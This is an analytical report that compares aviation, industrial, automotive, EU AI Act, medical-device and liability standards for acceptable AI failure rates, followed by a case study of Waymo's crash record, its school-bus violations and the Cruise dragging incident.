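The standards also examine different things. Some test a tool's mean performance, some its tail risk, and some the process its developer followed:

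| Standard | What it mainly tests | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system rules | Tail and process | Yes, in guidance |
| IEC 61508, for industrial safety systems | Tail, with process for software | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Mean, compared with good human drivers | No |
| EU rules for automated driving systems | Tail (deaths) and process | Indicative only |
| EU AI Act | Process | The developer sets its own |
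| Medical device rules | Mean for each type of error, and process | Set device by device |
| Negligence | Process | No |
| Product liability | Safety of the product, usually after one injury | No |

### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, starts with the effect of a failure and then works out how rare it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a limit for each "failure condition", such as the loss of all the flight instruments:

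| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

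The limit falls by a factor of 100 from each class to the next. A cap on expected harm would give the same pattern if each class were 100 times as harmful as the one before. But the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, which a cap on expected harm can't explain. A manufacturer can't normally satisfy this rule by calculating that a part will almost never break.

The target of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though people often quote it for a whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

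Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that time. If there are 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents is nine. The FAA doesn't treat its figures as goals for accident rates. Engineers worked them out for Concorde, and the FAA has kept them because the results in service have been acceptable.

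The regulation requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA gives one in a billion as a guide to what that means, but the figure isn't law. A manufacturer that meets it can still fall short of the regulation if experience shows that the failure does happen.

For hardware, engineers get such tiny probabilities by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out and two copies of the same program will make the same mistake. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it allows manufacturers to rely instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing requirements, checking them and verifying the design, with stricter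 steps where a failure would be worse. An AI model would mostly be assessed this way too, because engineers mostly can't calculate its probability of failure.

Aviation safety rules also depend on classifying the severity of failures correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so it did not prevent Boeing from designing MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document their assumptions about pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance does so.

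Aviation's limits would be extremely strict for a tool like Tool B. A pharmacist who asks it ten questions in an eight-hour day will get a severe error about once every 16,000 working hours. If each error seriously injures a patient, the "hazardous" limit would allow one every 10 million hours, so Tool B makes them about 600 times too often. The limit would also rule out the unaided pharmacists in the first section, who made two severe errors per 100,000 questions, about 250 times too often.

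### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and factories use electronic systems to prevent accidents, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest.

The unit depends on how often the system has to act. The testing company Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the standard's definitions. A "low demand" function acts at most once a year, a "high demand" function acts more often, and a "continuous" one keeps equipment safe as part of its normal operation. Engineers measure low demand functions by the chance of a dangerous failure each time they are needed, and the others by dangerous failures per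 hour:

| Level | Low demand: failures per demand | High demand or continuous: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Some secondary accounts mix up the two columns. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* lists the per-demand range for level 4 under a heading about failures per hour, which would mean a level 4 system could fail dangerously about once a year. The introduction to the standard itself, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), sets the lowest failure rates that anyone may claim for a single system at 1 in 100,000 per demand and 1 in a billion per hour.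 These match the lower limits of level 4 in the table and in a reference poster by the equipment maker PR electronics.

The columns are consistent because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A valve that is needed once a year and fails on 1 in 10,000 demands fails dangerously about once in 100 million hours.

Severity determines the level indirectly. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the plant's owners decide that an explosion should happen no more than once in 20,000 years. The safety valve can then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is level 3. If the owners later find that an explosion would reach a school, they might tighten the limit to once in 200,000 years. The valve can then fail on at most one demand in 20,000, which is level 4. The IEC leaves the choice of the tolerable rate of explosions and the level for each function to committees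 for each industry and to the people who apply the standard.

The limit on claims is unusual and would suit AI well. A company that calculates one dangerous failure in a trillion hours for a single complex system still can't claim a rate below one in a billion hours. The IEC presents this as the best that such systems can currently achieve, and the limit also protects against calculations that look precise but rest on a wrong assumption.

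The numbers mean less for software than for valves. The IEC acknowledges that it is generally impossible to quantify the chance of systematic failures, which come from design mistakes rather than worn parts. A developer that follows all the standard's requirements for a given level may claim that level's failure rate without measuring it. Most AI errors are systematic in this sense, because they result from what the model learned. A level 4 label on an AI tool would therefore show that its developer had followed a strict process, but it would be much weaker evidence of how often the tool fails.

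### As safe as a good driver

Laws on driverless cars often compare them with human drivers. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

The standard of a careful driver is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 10% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes. The other drivers cause 60% of crashes over 90% of miles, so their crash rate is two thirds of the average. A self-driving car with a crash rate only 10% below average would not meet the standard. The real figure would have to be an estimate, because police records don't classify drivers as careful or careless.

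It is also unclear whether the comparison applies to a car's average performance, such as its crash rate, or to each manoeuvre. British criminal law uses almost the same words to define careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and courts apply them to what a driver did on one occasion. A driverless car could meet the standard on average, by crashing less often than good drivers, and still fail it on one occasion by doing something no good driver would, such as stopping on a railway crossing. Regulators can apply both tests, and US federal investigators have examined particular incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars despite the fleet's low crash rate.

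The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems suggests that an acceptable limit for bringing a system to market could be one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accident data for cars, buses and lorries. That is a little over a third of the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, which comes to about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 miles an hour. The EU limit is only indicative, and manufacturers can use another measure if they show that their vehicles don't add unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

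By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show directly that it meets the EU figure. The regulation therefore also relies on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, tests of difficult traffic situations and reports on incidents after launch.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones and places few requirements on most others. High-risk uses include grading exams and deciding who gets promoted, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

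The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the central rule on acceptable failure. Developers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and add safeguards for those that remain. They must then ensure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who decides, so in practice the developer makes the first judgment.

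Developers also have to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". They can choose the thresholds, but they have to do so before they see the results. The quality of the test depends on the metric. Tool B's developer might require 99% average accuracy, which the tool would easily meet, or fewer than one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers, which it would fail. Since the risk from each hazard has to be acceptable, a developer that relied only on average accuracy would have trouble defending its choice. But the article doesn't rule out a threshold of one dangerous dose in 10,000 answers.

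Article 15 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lives. Developers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The consistency requirement could help rule out erratic tools, though the article doesn't define a measure such as pass^k. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for more guidance so that the Act's safeguards stay effective as the technology changes.

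The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed compliance with these two articles until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam grading and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers that expect trouble complying therefore have a reason to launch early.

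One new ban shows how lawmakers can regulate rare outputs without setting an acceptable failure rate. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. For systems with other purposes, the ban applies if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. An image that nobody can produce again would probably not count, but a prompt that reliably produces one could, even if it made up only one in a billion uses.

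### Do people agree with the Act?

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, compared the Act's idea of acceptable risk with the public's. They chose 48 uses of AI. The Act bans 10 of them, treats 26 as high-risk and leaves 12 in the lowest category. They analysed responses from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each person saw four randomly chosen uses, rated on a scale from 0 to 6 the risk each posed to 13 rights and values, and said whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

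Participants rated every use as moderately risky. Average scores across all uses ranged from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for data protection, and the difference between banned and lowest-risk uses was always less than one point. If people had agreed with the Act, the banned uses would have scored near 6 and the least risky ones between 0 and 2. Most people wanted regulation for every use, including summarising books, but few wanted bans. Even for the banned uses that people disliked most, only about a quarter chose a ban.

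Participants also rated ten of the Act's requirements. Accuracy, robustness and safety had the highest average rating, 4.58, and human oversight had the lowest, 4.05. The gap is small, and they didn't have to give up one requirement to get another, so this result may not contradict the Danish survey, in which a physician's responsibility mattered far more than extra accuracy.

The study is better evidence of how people view different kinds of AI than of what failure rates they accept, because the descriptions were one line long and didn't say how often the system failed or what happened when it did. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined several applications of each use and rated cautiously. "Regulated in some way" could also mean anything from a label to a licence. The results support some minimum rules for all AI, which many legal scholars also want. But they don't show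 that people would treat AI book summaries and AI police predictions alike if they knew more about both.

Citizens and businesses also disagreed before the Act passed. In a 2020 public consultation, 55% of businesses agreed that only high-risk systems should face mandatory requirements, compared with 39% of citizens. The citizens chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. Lima and colleagues find the disagreement worrying because a company can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk.

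### Medical devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and manufacturers must reduce those risks as far as possible without making that balance worse. The severity of the possible harm determines how closely an outside body examines the device. Software for diagnosis or treatment decisions goes into the strictest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Unlike in aviation, a higher class doesn't come with a fixed limit on failures. AI in many of these devices will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028.

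In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Manufacturers of new kinds of device have to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For a diagnostic tool, the evidence usually includes sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

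In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Before the main trial, its developer set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The trial enrolled 900 people, and the device achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. If 1,000 people with diabetes use it and 100 of them have the damage, the results work out roughly as follows:

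| | Device refers the patient | Device clears the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with damage | 87 | 13 |
| 900 people without damage | 84 | 816 |

Sensitivity (the share of sick people a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) are much more useful together than a single accuracy figure. If 10% of a group has the disease, a device that cleared everybody would be 90% accurate but have zero sensitivity. Regulators can also set a separate target for each rate, based on the harm each error does. A missed case matters more if the disease is fast and fatal, and a false alarm matters more if it leads to surgery.

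Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative to a device that misses 13 cases in 100 is often no examination. The Swedish public described in the second section would probably have rejected a miss rate that high.

Sensitivity is an average, though, so it counts a patient with borderline damage the same as one who is about to go blind. The trial also had only about 200 participants with the damage, so it would probably have missed an error that affects one such patient in 1,000.

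This approach is harder to apply to generative tools because they don't have a short list of possible results. IDx-DR answers one question, but a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays can miss any of a hundred conditions, invent one, confuse left with right, or describe a tumour correctly and then recommend no follow-up. These mistakes differ in severity, and each would need its own sample of patients. The tool may also word its report differently on a second run, and experts may disagree about whether a vague sentence counts as an error. The FDA held a two-day meeting of outside advisers on such devices in November 2024.

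Each update also needs new evidence. The FDA lets manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan and the tests each new version must pass, so they don't need a new authorisation for every update. This works best when the developer can predict what an update will affect, which is harder for a large language model than for a detector with two outputs.

The biggest gap is in who has to follow the rules. Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, so a company that sells a chatbot for general use can often stay outside the medical device rules, even if millions of people ask it for diagnoses.

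### Negligence and defective products

Regulators usually act before an injury, and courts usually act after one. The most general route to compensation is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In a case from 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

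Tool B has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making a severe error in each answer. If a severe error causes $500,000 of harm, the expected loss is $25 per answer. If a pharmacist can check an answer in one minute and her time costs $60 an hour, the check costs $1, and a pharmacy that skips it is negligent. If the typical loss were $10,000, the expected loss would be 50 cents and the pharmacy could skip the check. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, and many judges and juries ask what a reasonable person would have done.

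The formula weighs expected harm, but it applies to one precaution at a time, so courts judging negligence look mainly at the precautions a developer took. A developer can lose despite an excellent average if it left out a cheap safeguard, and can win even when its tool kills someone if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the death. Following common practice isn't always a defence. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of the industry didn't provide them.

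US courts can also hold a company liable for a defective design, using one of two tests or a mixture of both. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Someone injured by Tool B could point to a version that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Tool B's accuracy of 99.495% would be little help to its developer, because the safer version would be just as accurate. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This favours people who suffer strange and severe failures, since ordinary users don't expect a fatal dose from a pharmacy tool. But a developer can argue that everyone now knows AI makes mistakes, and warnings under every answer strengthen that argument.

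Courts are still deciding whether an AI tool counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a case over a teenager's suicide proceed, treating the chatbot app Character.AI as a product, at least for claims about the app's design.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the revised directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

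It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that wrong advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. A chatbot company could argue that wrong advice doesn't make its product defective either. A person suing the company would reply that the chatbot produces the advice itself, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction of the software. This reply seems stronger the more the company sells the chatbot as a source of that kind of advice.

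### One failure or the whole record

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, published on another page of the website, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

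The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It didn't consider how often the chatbot was right, and Air Canada gave no evidence about that. Even if the chatbot had been right 99.9% of the time, Moffatt would have been given the same wrong information and lost the same amount. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many chatbots that give customers wrong information.

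A regulator looking at the same chatbot would start with the failure rate. At a million questions a day, Tool B gives about 50 severely wrong answers. The regulator may know that rate exactly but never find out why a particular patient believed one of those answers. Courts hear about only some of the 50. They examine those failures in detail, including what the victim understood and what the company could have done, but may never learn how common such failures are.

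Courts do sometimes consider a product's whole record. In 2018 an English judge compared the failure rates of metal hip replacements, which had failed early in some patients, with those of other hip replacements. The claimants lost because they hadn't proved that the metal hips were worse, although many of them had been through painful repeat operations. In 2001 another English judge had ruled on blood that infected patients with hepatitis C before a screening test was in use. Only a small share of donations carried the virus and doctors knew about the risk, but the judge held that each infected bag was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood.

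If a court applied the blood ruling and treated each AI answer like a bag of blood, one dangerous answer could be enough to show a defect, whereas under the hip ruling the claimant may have to show that the software fails more often than the alternatives. The artificial hip seems the closer comparison, since every user gets the same model and the directive treats the software as the product. The presumption of defect for obvious malfunctions would still help someone whose chatbot recommended a hundred times the safe dose of a drug.

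Lawsuits put a price on rare severe failures. If everyone Tool B injured won $500,000, its developer would pay an average of $25 per answer. If only one victim in 50 realised that the tool was to blame and sued, the developer would pay 50 cents per answer and have much less reason to fix the problem. Lawsuits also can't fully deter a failure that costs more than the company is worth. The UK partly avoids the problem of victims not claiming for driverless car crashes. A 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victims of a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, without proof that anyone was at fault.

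### Objections to numbers and to judgment

Critics of strict numerical limits usually object that nobody can run enough trials to verify them. Navaie adds that aviation's figure doesn't apply to advanced AI, because there are no long accident records, the ways it can fail are unclear and the systems keep changing. He thinks more severe possible harms should require stronger evidence, without a fixed probability as the target. He also argues that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, since people can ask it almost anything.

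This argument is convincing for a limit of one in a billion, but less so for a limit such as one in 100,000 on a narrow task, which a large developer can test. A limit that nobody can test directly may also be useful if it forces a better design. Aircraft makers, for example, have to install backup systems to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, because no single part is reliable enough.

Backups work less well for AI because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, and the tool responds only when they agree. If their errors are independent, the tool will give a dangerous answer to at most one question in a million. If the second model repeats one in ten of the first one's dangerous errors, the rate is one in 10,000. A developer would therefore have to measure how often the models' errors overlap before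 claiming the one-in-a-million rate.

Companies can also game a limit. They can test on easy questions, classify a failure as less severe than it is, or divide one danger into ten smaller ones that each get their own allowance. The FAA guards against this last one by adding up all the combinations of faults that could lead to the same catastrophe and comparing the total with the limit. It has no such formula for checking that a failure is in the right class, which takes experts who are willing to challenge the manufacturer. The two 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when experts don't challenge the manufacturer's classification. But gaming isn't a good reason to avoid numerical limits, because a company can misclassify a risk just as easily when it only has to call the risk acceptable.

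Open-ended standards have the opposite problem, since they let the developer decide what failure rate is acceptable. Under the AI Act, two companies could sell similar high-risk tools even if one accepts a dangerous answer in every 10,000 and the other accepts one in every million. Buyers might not know the difference, because developers have to state accuracy and describe known risks in the instructions but don't have to say how often severe failures occur.

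Defenders of the Act can reply that no single number would suit both exam grading and surgery, and that developers have to document their reasoning for the authorities to inspect. Technical standards are also supposed to define words like "appropriate" more specifically, but they don't exist yet. Until they do, an inspector who thinks one dangerous answer in 10,000 is too many will have little to cite against a developer who disagrees.

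## What happened when driverless cars crashed less often than people?

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has better evidence of average safety than almost any other maker of AI products. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers. But they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal throughout the United States because children may be crossing the road.

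### Fifty million driverless miles

The strongest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They counted crashes serious enough to report to police:

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
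|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate. In Austin its rate was 4% higher, but that result means very little, because one fewer crash would have made the rate there 48% lower than the human rate.

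Raw crash counts would have made Waymo look much worse. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore merged 1,692 reports from Waymo and other companies into 977 incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving or involved no real crash. That left 736.

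They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted every "maybe" as a yes. Only 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. The study has no crash rates for other companies because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

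This method depends on judgment, but the main result would hold even if many of those judgments were wrong. The researchers excluded 308 crashes of driverless Waymos as too minor, and they would have to be wrong about nearly half of them for Waymo's crash rate to match the human one.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go. Its figures for human drivers cover whole urban areas, so San Francisco's include Oakland, which Waymo did not serve. The baseline is the average driver, not the careful and competent one in UK law. About half the driverless Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but also a possible benefit to the public, as long as robotaxis don't add too much traffic.

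The study also counts only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone still adds to its crash-free distance.

### Waymo's own figures, and deaths

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, which implies about 3 of these severe crashes instead of 58. In Austin, where Waymo has driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes, so the IIHS result there was probably bad luck.

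Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it publishes the data behind them, and they broadly agree with the IIHS results. How much safer its cars look depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study used 1.27. Waymo's baseline is higher partly because it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Even so, Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is about half the IIHS baseline.

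These comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo's 50 million miles are much weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had none. Cars no safer than people would have had about a one-in-three chance of also having none.

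Over the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars have been in at least two. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Two instead of six is encouraging, but even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough, but their figure assumed no deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

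Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. A record built mostly by older versions can't rule out a new fault in the latest one. The trouble with school buses, for example, began with an update.

### Passing school buses

Waymo later described the fault in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

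On 22 September someone filmed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had probably already happened.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

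Waymo installed a fix on all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district asked the company to stop driving during usual student pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, along with data on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The company filed it eight days later for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

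The violations continued. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a wide street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next:

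1. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
4. The worker answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone. The Waymo's software at first did better than the other five drivers, but it then made the same mistake because a person serving as a safeguard gave it the wrong answer. This fault was different from the one in the recall, and the correction Waymo described in November would not have prevented it. It was no less dangerous for the students, and the car was driving at a time of day when the district had asked Waymo not to.

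In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos to find out whether the fix had worked. The agency said most of the violations it had identified came after the fix. That could be true even if the rate per mile had halved, because the fleet may have driven many more miles after the fix than with the faulty software. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the fix may have been several times longer. The fleet also drove more, reaching over 4 million miles a week by June 2026, according to Waymo (2026).

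Outsiders can't calculate Waymo's rate of school bus violations because NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. They would also need to know how often Waymos encounter stopped school buses. Nineteen violations in 200 encounters would be alarming, but 19 in 20,000 might be better than human drivers. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is good news if true, but police and cameras don't catch every violation. The NTSB was still investigating in November and had not announced a probable cause.

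Two other recalls in 2026 involved failures that would look just as strange to a passenger. In one, NHTSA warned that a Waymo might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. In the other, it warned that a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo had no permanent fix for either when NHTSA acknowledged the recalls, so it restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. These restrictions, like Replit's separation of its databases, reduce the danger without improving the software.

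### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, it was drop-off time and the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

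If Waymo's model is right, the car's quick reaction prevented a much worse injury, since a car moving at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one moving at 6. But the model starts with the car travelling at 17. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough before that, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, so the car may well have been going too fast even if it reacted better than a person would have.

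This case is weaker evidence against Waymo than the school bus violations are, because it was a single crash and any driver could face the danger of a child running out from behind a parked car. The bus violations formed a pattern, and passing a bus with its stop arm out is wrong whether or not a child appears.

### Cruise

Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, also reported in September 2023 that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues could not check a claim like this because they had no suitable mileage figures for Cruise.

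On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then treated the impact as a minor collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A person would probably have known that someone was under the car, or at least got out to look.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said that Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play regulators the whole video over a poor internet connection, and had not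 mentioned the dragging aloud.

The crash and the company's conduct had separate consequences. Cruise recalled its software to fix how the car behaved after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for sending NHTSA incomplete reports, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. California might have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had been open from the start, but Cruise would probably have had a better chance of getting them back.

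The crash in which a Cruise car dragged the woman was one in more than a million miles, so it barely affected the company's crash rate. Hiding details of a crash is more damaging, because regulators rely on companies' reports to calculate that rate.

### What people objected to

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for a few hours on school days, when the known fault could do the most harm. It did not dispute that the cars crash less often than people, or ask Waymo to leave the city. Waymo would have lost some fares but kept the rest of its service running. The pause might also have put a few more human drivers near the buses, and the events of 12 January show that human drivers aren't a safe alternative.

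Regulators also looked at particular failures. NHTSA's latest inquiry is about whether one fix worked, which a low overall crash rate can't show. Waymo seems to accept the distinction. It says its crash comparison isn't meant to show what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses a separate safety review to decide whether its cars are "safe enough". It also went ahead with the recall after looking at how often people pass school buses. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a driverless service safe.

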